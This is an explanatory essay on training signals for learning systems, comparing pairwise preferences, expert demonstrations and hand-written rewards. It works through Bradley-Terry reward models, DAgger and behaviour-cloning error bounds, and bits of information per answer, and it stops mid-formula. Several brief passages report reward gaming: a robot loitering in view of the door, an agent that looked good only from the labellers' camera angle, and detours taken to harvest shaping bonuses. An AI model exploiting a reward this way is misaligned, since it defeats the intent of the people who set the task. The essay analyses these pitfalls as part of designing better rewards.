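# Pairwise preferences, expert demonstrations and hand-written rewards as training signals

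## Three ways to tell a learning system what is wanted

Programs that act, such as robots, game players and chatbots, need some signal from people about which behaviour is good. People can supply it in three main ways. They can give the right action at every step (expert demonstrations, or expert labels), write a formula that scores every step (hand-written rewards), or say which of two pieces of behaviour is better (pairwise preferences). A choice between two outputs conveys very little information, yet it became the standard way to train language models on human judgement. The usual argument for it is that people find such choices easier to make consistently.

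The example here is a simulated delivery robot that moves over a grid map of a small town. At each step it can go one cell north, south, east or west, and a run lasts 100 steps. The robot should deliver a parcel to a door 40 cells from the start, and there are flower beds and pedestrians on the way.

The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses a move in each situation. (A language model's policy chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far.) The sequence of situations and moves in one run is a trajectory, and a short stretch of it is a segment or clip. A reward is a number attached to a step, and the rewards of a run add up to its return. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase the expected return. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from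 Human Feedback* that the reward alone determines whether a decision counts as good, so choosing the reward defines the task.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) divides the field into algorithms that maximise a reward and algorithms that reduce the difference between the learner's behaviour and an expert's. Pairwise preferences fit awkwardly into that division because the person never states a reward, but the program usually ends up with one.

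### Labelled moves

To give a demonstration, an expert drives the robot from the start to the door while the program records each situation and the expert's move. One run yields 100 labelled moves. Behaviour cloning treats these as ordinary training data and fits a policy that predicts the expert's move from the situation. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that mounted cameras on a hiker, labelled the pictures of the forest trail with the direction the hiker took, and trained a network on them. The network then flew a quadrotor down the trail, without anyone having to write down what makes a good flight.

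A demonstration covers only the situations the expert gets into. If the robot takes one wrong turn, it may end up in an alley where the expert never drove, and the data don't show what to do there. With per-step expert labels, the robot drives and the expert gives the right move for each situation the robot reached. The expert still supplies 100 moves, but for a different 100 situations. Data that come from the learner's own behaviour are called on-policy.

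*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the standard algorithm here. It begins with ordinary demonstrations and a policy cloned from them. That policy then runs, the expert labels the situations it visited, and a new policy trains on the old and new labels together. This cycle repeats. In an optional variant, the expert controls a fraction of the early steps, because a policy with little training reaches situations that a better one would never encounter. Ross and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, errors grow much more slowly with the length of the run than with cloning alone. The method requires an expert who stays available throughout training and can identify the right action without having steered into the situation.

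### A formula with a few weighted terms

A hand-written reward is usually a weighted sum of features, that is, of quantities the program can measure. For the delivery robot a designer might write:

reward for a step = 0.1 × (cells gained toward the door) − 0.5 × (1 if on a flower bed) − 2 × (1 if touching a pedestrian)

A move away from the door counts as a gain of −1. A run that reaches the door has a return of 40 × 0.1 = 4 if it harms nothing, and 3 if it crosses two cells of flower bed.

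Writing this reward takes minutes, and it can then score millions of runs without anyone watching. Choosing the weights is harder. Weights of 0.5 and 0.1 make one trampled cell as bad as losing five cells of progress, a ratio few people could defend. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same linear form for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The features include the arm's distance from a laptop and from a person, its height above the table and how upright the cup is. The paper assumes that the features are known and has the robot infer the weights from human input, so the designer doesn't have to set them.

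The formula above is a dense reward, since it gives a score at every step. A sparse reward would give 1 for reaching the door and 0 for everything else. It is much harder to get wrong, but a robot that wanders at random will score zero at every step and have nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that it ranks among the hardest games for reinforcement learning. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that shaping often rewards behaviour that merely tends to accompany success. For example, if a designer rewards the robot for every step spent in sight of the door, because good runs end there, the robot may stay across the street with the parcel instead of delivering it.

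### A choice between two recorded runs

In the third regime, the supervisor watches recordings of two runs and picks the better one, without pointing to particular steps or giving a reason.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this method up to deep neural networks. They showed labellers clips of one to two seconds instead of full runs. Labellers could also mark two clips as equally good, which was recorded as an even split, or as impossible to compare, which excluded the pair from the data.

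*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating, or absolute score, as a number given to a single target, from 1 to 10 in its experiments, and a comparison as a judgment that one segment is better than, worse than or equal to another. A 7 means little without some idea of what a 5 looks like, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that the learner's current policy tends to become the unstated baseline. A delivery that looked impressive in the first hour of training may look mediocre by the tenth. In a comparison, the baseline is the other clip, which the evaluator can see.

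In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people used different numbers of rating classes and often gave different ratings to runs with comparable returns. The sample is small, however, and ratings alone cannot show that the same people would have been more consistent when comparing pairs of runs.

### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, a program needs an assumption about how people make them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies methods for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each run has a hidden score R, and the chance that a person prefers run A to run B is a logistic function of the difference:

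P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose the supervisor's hidden scores match the formula for the delivery robot. The clean run scores 4 and the run over two cells of flower bed scores 3. The gap is 1, so the chance that the supervisor picks the clean run is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. If the other run crosses four cells and scores 2, the gap is 2 and the chance rises to 88%. If the two runs have equal scores, the chance is 50%.

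The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions, so comparisons can show that one run is better than another, but not that either is good. The supervisor's errors are useful because their frequency indicates the size of the gap, with an 88% split implying a larger gap than a 73% split. A supervisor who always picked the cleaner run would reveal the order of the runs but not the size of the gaps between them, a point that Kaufmann and colleagues make about perfectly reliable labellers in general.

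People also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the options are. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This lowers the 88% to about 84% and caps the prediction at 95%, however large the gap. Merker and colleagues also correct for attention by leaving out any feature the person did not look at. If the supervisor never noticed the flower beds, the choice is not evidence about them.

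The next stage turns choices between runs into scores for single steps. A reward model is a function, typically a neural network, that takes a situation and a move and returns a number. The sum of these numbers over a run is used as R in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable under the model. If the model gave a run a 73% chance of being picked and the person picked it, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picked the other run, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the network changes more.

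A single answer compares only the totals of two runs, so it doesn't show whether the losing run lost at step 12 or at step 80. But over hundreds of pairs, steps on flower beds appear more often in the losing runs, so a model that gives those steps low scores predicts the choices better. Once the model has learned this pattern, it can score any step, including steps in runs that nobody watched. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, while the reinforcement learning algorithm received a reward at every step. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents this dense reward as the attraction of preferences for robots that see through cameras, since one based on images is hard to design by hand.

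So the model turns a sparse human signal into a dense one. It does this by generalising from the human answers, and it can generalise wrongly. If most of the flower beds lie in the north of the town, the model may learn to penalise going north. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Tien and others on this failure, known as causal confusion, and trace it to how little information each comparison carries.

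### What to measure

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and condensed their many notions of good feedback into seven criteria. The three that bear most directly on the choice between signals are informativeness (how much information each answer gives), ease (how little burden falls on the human) and precision (how consistent the answers are).

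Information per answer is how far one answer narrows down what the person might want. A demonstrated move chosen from four options gives at most two bits, and a choice between two runs gives at most one. But an answer can take a second or several minutes, so one signal may give more information per answer and another more per minute. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame.

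Human burden covers time, effort and expertise, and a signal can demand little of one and much of another. In one study, contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and then took three to five seconds per comparison. A demonstrator must be able to do the task, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. Someone writing a reward function must be able to program and must know which features matter. The differences in effort are less clear. Zhang and colleagues caution that watching two trajectories before every answer may take more time or thought than other feedback does. Merker and colleagues compared workload questionnaires from twelve people who answered preference queries with those from twelve others who had corrected a robot arm by moving it with their hands. Physical demand was far lower for the queries (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload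 was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small, and with physical demand left out the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. The reduction in physical work is a real benefit, but it is not evidence that comparing takes less mental effort.

Consistency can mean agreement with oneself on another day, with other people, or with the truth. Supervisors can be unanimous and still be wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues recall an agent that learned behaviour which looked good only from the labellers' camera angle. It can also be unclear what the truth is. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study with five volunteers in which, for some comparisons, most labellers preferred the clip with the lower return because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen displayed both returns. Those labellers were wrong according to the reward formula,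 but the paper treats such cases as the reason to collect preferences at all.

### The claim about comparisons

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips mainly because they found it "much easier" for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially in simulated robot control. This was an observation from their own work, and they reported no measurement of how consistent people were in either format. Later papers often repeat it as settled. *CueLearner* (2025) states it as fact about human trainers, and Merker and colleagues call preference queries a "low-effort channel". *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* says only that comparisons are widely used because they are assumed to be easier.

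The full claim is that people give comparisons more consistently than the alternatives, and that this consistency makes up for how little information each comparison provides. Either part could fail without the other. Most statements of the claim set comparisons against ratings, but beating ratings would not show that comparisons beat expert demonstrations or a carefully written reward. Kaufmann and colleagues go further and hold that interactive feedback is much easier to provide than demonstrations, but ease is only one of the three measures.

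Christiano and colleagues ran one direct test of scores against comparisons. In simulated robot control, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained on scores. In Atari games, neither was consistently better. Both kinds of label came from a program with access to the true reward, so the results show how well a machine learns from error-free labels, but not how reliably people can provide them.

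## Theory of per-step expert labels

Behaviour cloning gives a policy no guidance away from the expert's routes, so small errors can grow, a problem called compounding error. Suppose a clone of the delivery robot's driver picks the wrong move 1% of the time on the driver's routes. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of at least one wrong move. Once it has left the driver's routes, the 1% error rate no longer applies. Its next move is more likely to be wrong and may take the robot even further from anything in the data.

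### How far one mistake can spread

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the clone can do than the expert. Suppose a run has T steps, each with a cost between 0 (good) and 1 (bad), and let ε be the average chance per step that the clone departs from the expert's move in the situations the expert visits. Then the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

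The proof, which *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) reproduces, splits the run at the first mistake. The clone makes the same moves as the expert until then, so it incurs the same costs. After the mistake, the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 at every step. The chance that a mistake has happened by any given step is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε over the whole run. Each of the T steps therefore has an expected extra cost of at most Tε, so the total is at most T²ε.

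For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 lost steps, so the clone could fail at every step of the run. This bound is somewhat pessimistic. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds up the cases directly, counting a first mistake at step t as the loss of that step and all later ones. With these numbers, the sum is about 37 lost steps on average, compared with one if mistakes did not affect later steps.

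Some tasks do show quadratic growth, so no general bound based only on ε can avoid it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence using its previous output. If the program errs 1% of the time when the previous output is correct, then by Kääriäinen's formula it will make about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 when it relies on its own outputs.

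### DAgger line by line

DAgger, which collects labels on the learner's own runs, goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy.
2. In round i, set up a mixed driver that makes the expert's move with probability β and the learner's move otherwise.
3. Let the mixed driver complete one or more runs of T steps.
4. For every situation on those runs, record the move the expert would make, whoever was driving.
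5. Add these labels to the data from all earlier rounds.
6. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to line 2.
7. After N rounds, keep the policy that did best in validation.

In the first round β is usually 1, so the expert chooses every action and the data are ordinary demonstrations. After that, the designer can set β to 0 at once or shrink it gradually, for example by halving it each round. As long as the expert still chooses some actions, the runs differ from those the learner would produce alone. Ross and colleagues bound this difference by 2Tβ, which is informative only once β falls below 1/T. For runs of 100 steps, halving β each round brings it below this threshold in round 8, while multiplying it by 0.9 takes until round 45.

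The proof depends on keeping the old data. Each policy trains on the data from every round so far, so it is the best policy in hindsight for those rounds. For suitable loss functions, this strategy has "no regret", meaning its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy for all of them. If that average is low, at least one policy in the series must have a low error in the situations it reaches itself, which cloning alone can't guarantee.

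To turn this into a bound on cost, Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the expert immediately takes over and finishes the run. If the learner's error rate on its own runs is ε, its extra cost is at most uTε. DAgger achieves this bound, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

The argument starts with a run that the expert controls entirely and replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. The learner controls the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls the whole run. Each replacement affects the cost only if the learner would choose a different move at that step, and then by at most u. Over T replacements, the change in cost adds up to at most uTε.

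With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1 when u = 1, compared with 100 for cloning. On an open street, a wrong move sets the delivery robot back about two steps, one wasted and one to return, so u and the bound are both about 2. If one wrong move can drop the robot into a canal, from which even the expert can't recover, u is close to T, the bound is near 100, and DAgger has no guaranteed advantage.

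This comparison is slightly too favorable to DAgger because the two error rates refer to different situations. Cloning only has to fit the expert's routes, but DAgger has to fit all the situations that a series of imperfect learners encountered, and a simple policy may fit those less well. If DAgger's error rate rises to 5%, its bound for u = 1 is 5 instead of 1.

### The number of labels

These bounds assume unlimited runs in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the theorem in the same paper requires on the order of u²T² runs, and the expert labels all T steps of each. For T = 100 and u = 1, that is 10,000 runs and a million labels, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. At three seconds per label, the expert would work for more than 800 hours. With u = 2, all these figures quadruple. Ross and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis might lower the requirement to about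 T log T runs, or roughly 46,000 labels for T = 100.

Their own tests needed far fewer than a million labels. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct steering for each image. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. The cloned policy did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds, and it never fell after 15 rounds, or about 15,000 labels. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that mixes several policies at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

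In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labels. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from a distance, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one. With β halved each round, DAgger's Mario averaged 3,030 units on stages about 4,250 long. It averaged slightly less, 2,980, when the expert controlled Mario only in the first round, possibly because many of the early labels then showed Mario stuck in the same place. Multiplying β by 0.9 each round made learning much slower, as one would expect, since the expert was still choosing about 14% of the moves in round 20.

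The third test was handwriting recognition, with about 6,600 words. The program read each word from left to right and used its guess for one letter to help with the next. It got 82% of letters right when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with the previous letter always correct, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small because an earlier mistake changes only a small part of the input. The labels took no extra work, since the correct letter is the same whatever the program guessed before.

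Only the kart test needed a person to label situations the learner had chosen, and Ross and colleagues did not measure how consistent those labels were.

### Cloning without quadratic growth

For years the quadratic bound was the main theoretical reason to prefer DAgger over cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can avoid this bound with a different loss function and some added assumptions.

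The older analysis counts wrong moves, whereas Foster and colleagues train with the logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the policy gave to the expert's move. Reward models train on the same kind of penalty. The sum of these penalties over a run measures how probable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of moves. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the chance that the trained policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run is then at most on the order of ln|Π|/n, however long the run is.

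The older proof bounds the chance of a disagreement during a run by Tε, which introduces one of its two factors of T. Bounding the chance directly removes that factor. It doesn't return when the learner acts in place of the expert, because the two pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, the largest total reward a run can earn, so the gap to the expert is of the order of R ln|Π|/n. If the delivery robot can earn up to 1 at every step, R is 100 and the gap grows linearly with the length of the run. If it earns only a single point for the delivery, R is 1 and the gap doesn't depend on length.

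The result depends on several conditions:

- One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do. With separate parameters for each step, ln|Π| itself grows with T and the quadratic growth returns when every step carries a reward.
- The expert must always make the same move in the same situation. With an expert who varies, the error shrinks only with the square root of n, and the number of demonstrations can again grow with T².

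Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no interactive method can do better in general. Their lower bound is of order T/n and holds even when recovering from a mistake reduces total reward by only 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had already found that, for problems with a limited number of situations, querying the expert does not help in the worst case.

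Their experiments fit the theory. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap to the expert did not grow with the length of the run. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, but there longer sequences also require a more complex expert. In all these experiments, each learner had the same neural network architecture as its expert, so it was always possible for the learner to match the expert exactly. This is not guaranteed when the expert is a human driver.

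Interaction can still help in particular cases, as in two examples that Foster and colleagues call somewhat contrived. In the first, the expert's first move follows a very complicated random pattern, but a simple second move can correct any first move. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn the correction from a handful of runs. In the second, one situation reveals which of two experts the learner is dealing with, but the expert never visits that situation. Neither cloning nor DAgger will find it, but an algorithm that deliberately explores will.

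### Counting single labels

Their lower bound counts whole labelled runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labels instead, which is a closer measure of the expert's time. Their variant of DAgger lets the learner act, picks one situation at random from the run, asks the expert to label it and updates the policy immediately. A hundred labels then come from a hundred different runs, each by a slightly improved policy.

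Let C be the cost of one such label relative to one step of a demonstration. Li and Zhang's guarantee is better than cloning's when C is well below R/u. For the delivery robot with R = 100 and u = 2, R/u is 50, so asking for labels could be worthwhile even if each one cost many times as much as a demonstrated move. In four simulated control tasks with 1,000 steps per run, their method often needed far fewer labels than cloning, and on several tasks it did as well or better with half as many. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The expert was again a trained network.

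They also prove that combining demonstrations with questions to the expert can beat using either alone. In their example, the expert walks along the edge of a cliff. A learner that starts without demonstrations keeps falling off before it can ask anything useful, and one with only demonstrations gets stuck in a rest area that the expert never enters. A learner that sees some demonstrations of the edge and asks a few questions about the rest area solves the task.

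### When the learner cannot match the expert

The robot can't match the expert exactly if the driver can see around a corner and the robot's camera can't, or if its network is too small. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that length then matters again. Even if some available policy comes close to the expert, cloning with logarithmic loss can return one whose error is larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to T. The same limit applies to any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the objectives of interactive methods such as DAgger. A method that keeps the factor constant exists in principle, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do this even for a simple class of models.

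Continuous actions cause a different problem. The delivery robot can copy any of its four moves exactly, but a robot arm that sets joint angles will always be slightly off. Because the arm departs from the expert in every run, a bound on the chance of any departure is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems that no learner can distinguish using the demonstrations, where the expert's way of steering one would destabilise the other.

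This result applies to smooth, deterministic policies. Simchowitz and colleagues find that more complex policies can avoid the problem, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops these two remedies, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies what happens when the learner rounds continuous actions to a finite set. The exponential growth is a worst case, and the walking task of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions, showed no sign of it. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method can rule out exponential growth from demonstrations alone, which is a reason to collect labels on the learner's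 own runs.

### An expert who sometimes slips

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that every label is right. In its model, a random move replaces the expert's with probability η at each step, and the learner should match the expert without these random moves.

For cloning, expert mistakes can multiply the number of demonstrations needed by 1/(1−η)^(T+2), where η is the chance of a mistake at each step and T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, this factor is about 2.8 if the expert errs 1% of the time, about 190 at 5% and about 46,000 at 10%. The factor grows so quickly because a mistake during a demonstration changes the rest of the run. At a 10% error rate, only about one run in 38,000 has no mistakes, so the data may hardly show what the later part of a good run looks like. If the learner controls the robot and the expert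 only labels, a mistake makes one label wrong but doesn't change the robot's path. The number of runs needed then grows at most with the square of the run length, and a 10% error rate multiplies it by only about 1.2.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small network that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes out the intermediate steps. With a perfect expert, cloning learned fastest. When each of the expert's tokens had a 20% chance of being corrupted, and everything after the first corrupted token was noise, cloning learned nothing from more than a million expert interactions, while their interactive method reached perfect accuracy. Two standard forms of on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model labels the learner's own text, also failed. Both sample the learner's tokens at random, whereas the interactive method always takes the most probable one, so it seems to matter which of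 the learner's outputs the expert labels.

### What the theory assumes about the expert

DAgger's expert must know the right move even in situations a competent driver would never get into. The definition of u also assumes that the expert could take over there and finish the run. The Mario planner could do this because it could simulate the consequences of every button press. A person has no such simulator, and Li and Zhang mention that people can become inconsistent when they relabel a run afterwards. The theorems don't account for this inconsistency, since they treat the expert as a fixed rule that gives the same answers whether driving or watching.

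They also measure success only against the expert. If the driver always cuts across the same flower bed, a perfectly trained robot will too, and more labels will only make it copy the habit more reliably. The results of Sriraman and colleagues cover slips but not habits like this one. When the learner doesn't know the pattern of the slips, their guarantee requires the right move to be the expert's most likely answer in every situation. If a person usually gives the wrong label in some situation, the learner can't tell that it is wrong.

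## How much each signal can tell the learner

An expert who labels 100 moves gives the learner 100 answers, while a supervisor who picks the better of two runs gives it one. Information theory measures this difference in bits. One bit can halve the number of possibilities, so 10 bits can single out one of about 1,000 candidate reward functions.

### Counting bits

A choice between two runs carries its full 1 bit only if the supervisor never picks the wrong one. Suppose the supervisor errs with probability p and the learner considered both answers equally likely beforehand. The answer then carries 1 − H(p) bits, where

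H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The answer to a pairwise comparison can carry about 0.53 bits if the supervisor errs 10% of the time, and about 0.12 bits at 30%. Singling out one of 1,000 candidates therefore takes at least 10 answers from a supervisor who never errs, about 19 at a 10% error rate and about 84 at 30%. The value of comparisons depends heavily on how often people err, which only experiments can show. It also depends on which pairs are compared. If the learner is already 90% sure which run the supervisor will pick, even an error-free answer carries only 0.47 bits.

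A rating can carry more information than a comparison. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score from 1 to 10 can carry log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and that the rater has to watch only one run. But few raters can use ten grades reliably. With three equally common grades (good, middling and bad), the maximum is 1.58 bits. If 30% of those grades are wrong, with the errors split evenly between the other two, 0.40 bits remain. A comparison with 10% errors carries 0.53 bits, so greater consistency can make up for having fewer options. But each comparison requires watching two runs, so in this example ratings still provide more information per run, 0.40 bits compared with 0.27.

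A ranking of K outputs carries at most log₂(K!) bits, since there are K! possible orders. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons but at most 4.6 bits, because the comparisons overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, the result for A and C adds nothing. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 comparisons but at most 18.5 bits.

An expert's 100 labels for one delivery run carry up to 200 bits, at up to 2 bits per label. This maximum applies when the learner has no idea what the expert will do. Once the learner predicts the expert's moves with 90% confidence, and is right that often, a label carries about 0.63 bits and a run about 63. At 99%, a run carries about 10 bits. For language models, the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* similarly estimates that each token of training text supplies up to 16 bits early in training and about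 3 by the end.

The signal that gives the learner the most information per minute can therefore change during training. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver makes one move per second and a supervisor needs four seconds per comparison. At first, the driver supplies up to 120 bits a minute, but this falls to about 6 once the learner predicts 99% of the moves. The supervisor supplies about 8 bits a minute throughout, if the pairs are well chosen and 10% of the judgments are wrong.

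A person supplies a written reward only once. The robot's formula has three weights. If the designer picked each from 100 plausible values, the weights hold about 20 bits of information, in addition to whatever went into choosing the features. Over a million runs, the formula produces 100 million scores. These scores follow from the formula and the robot's movements, so they contain no further information about what the designer wants. Likewise, a reward model's scores contain no more information from people than the comparisons it was trained on.

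### Bits that concern the task

Only some of this information is useful. Suppose the door is 20 cells north and 20 cells east of the start, with nothing in the way. There are about 138 billion equally good shortest routes. The driver's 40 moves carry up to 80 bits. About 43 of these show that the robot should take some shortest route to this door, and the other 37 show only which one the driver took. Behaviour cloning penalises the learner for getting either part wrong.

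*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that in supervised training, a language model learns to reproduce a worked solution token by token, and nothing in the solution marks which features made it correct. The paper contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where the model writes k solutions of its own and receives a reward for each. If the reward is only right or wrong, it provides at most k bits of useful information per problem. But over many samples, features that lead to correct answers keep occurring with the reward, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out.

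They tested this by limiting how much a model could change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems while adjusting only 13 numbers. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%. Supervised training worked best with at least a million numbers. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, which is about the maximum for one labelled run of the delivery robot.

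This supports the view that a small amount of relevant information can be enough, but only for a model that already has most of the skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training may mainly have changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. They tested only mathematics, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many adjustable numbers. The reward also came from an automatic check of the answer. A human judge can also reward irrelevant features, such as a confident tone, and more samples would then reinforce those features instead of cancelling them out.

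Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports related results with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In one experiment, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per answer, the training supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA, with 3 million adjustable numbers, learned as well as a version in which every weight could change. But in supervised training on large datasets, small versions of LoRA ran out of capacity.

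*LLM-as-a-Coach* compares scores with written feedback. A comment of 1,024 tokens could in principle carry about 17,600 bits, over 5,000 times as much as a score from 1 to 10. Ye and colleagues caution that the usable part may be much smaller. In their experiments, training on written feedback usually beat training on scores, but only by a few points on most tests.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, explains that reinforcement learning can make a small, precise change to a model. Rewards supply far too little information to teach a skill such as language from scratch. They are also least informative when the learner is weak. If 1% of attempts succeed, a success-or-failure signal carries about 0.08 bits per attempt. A comparison can still be informative when both attempts fail, because a supervisor can say which came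 closer. But if the two attempts are equally good, the supervisor's choice is random and carries no useful information.

### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe all these signals with one model. Whatever form the feedback takes, the person has chosen one option from a set, and each option corresponds to some behaviour of the robot. The chance of choosing option c is

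P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over all options c′

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0, the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

| Signal | Options | Behaviour the choice stands for |
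|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The two runs on the screen | The run the person picked |
| Demonstration | Every run the expert could have driven | The run the expert drove |
| Written reward | Every formula the designer might have written | What the robot does under that formula in training |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, punishment | The robot's run, or the run the person expected |
| Off switch | Press it, leave it alone | A run that stops there, or the run as planned |

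In the simplest version of the model, the person never errs. A comparison then shows that one run is at least as good as one other, which rules out every reward function that would rank the other run higher. A demonstration shows that the expert's run is at least as good as every alternative, so it can rule out far more reward functions. For a per-step label, the options are the four moves, and the reward of a move is the total the robot can still earn after making it.

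Learning from demonstrations carries a risk because the program has to infer which options the expert had. If a driver avoids a street because of a closed gate that is missing from the program's data, the program may infer that the driver dislikes the street. In a pairwise comparison, the program doesn't have to infer the options because both are shown.

Under the model, a program should also treat a hand-written reward as evidence rather than as a formula that settles every score. Jeon and colleagues take this approach from earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and others, and assume the designer chose the reward because it produced good behaviour in the training environments. If the training town had no pedestrians, weights of 2 and 200 for touching one would have produced the same runs. The designer's choice between them is therefore weak evidence about how much a pedestrian matters, and a cautious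 robot should remain uncertain.

Jeon and colleagues also simulated a program that could ask for either demonstrations or comparisons. It had to find the weights of three features in grid worlds, and at each of ten turns it picked the question that should rule out the most candidate weights. Demonstrations narrowed the candidates quickly and then stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but eventually more precise, and a mixture combined both strengths. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which labels lose value as the learner improves. However, the simulated person made no mistakes, and the experiment counted every question equally, regardless of how long a real person would take to answer it.

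### Bonuses that change the best policy

Several reward functions may fit even unlimited feedback. This is harmless if they all lead to the same behaviour, so it helps to know which changes to a reward don't change the best policy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) answered this question for bonuses that a designer adds to speed up learning.

Suppose the delivery robot receives 10 points for reaching the door and loses 0.1 per step, and the run ends on arrival or after 100 steps. The direct route takes 40 steps and scores 10 − 4 = 6. To guide the robot, the designer adds 0.3 for every step toward the door, which raises the direct route's score to 18. But the robot can now step away from the door and back, losing 0.2 for the two steps and gaining a bonus of 0.3. If it does this 30 times and arrives at step 100, it scores 21, so the slowest delivery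 now scores highest.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

To fix the problem, the designer can charge 0.3 for every step away from the door. Each detour then earns no bonus overall. Every route that reaches the door collects exactly 12 extra points, so the direct route scores 18 and the slow one 12, the same gap of 6 as without any bonus. In general, the designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus for a move a from s to s′:

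F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

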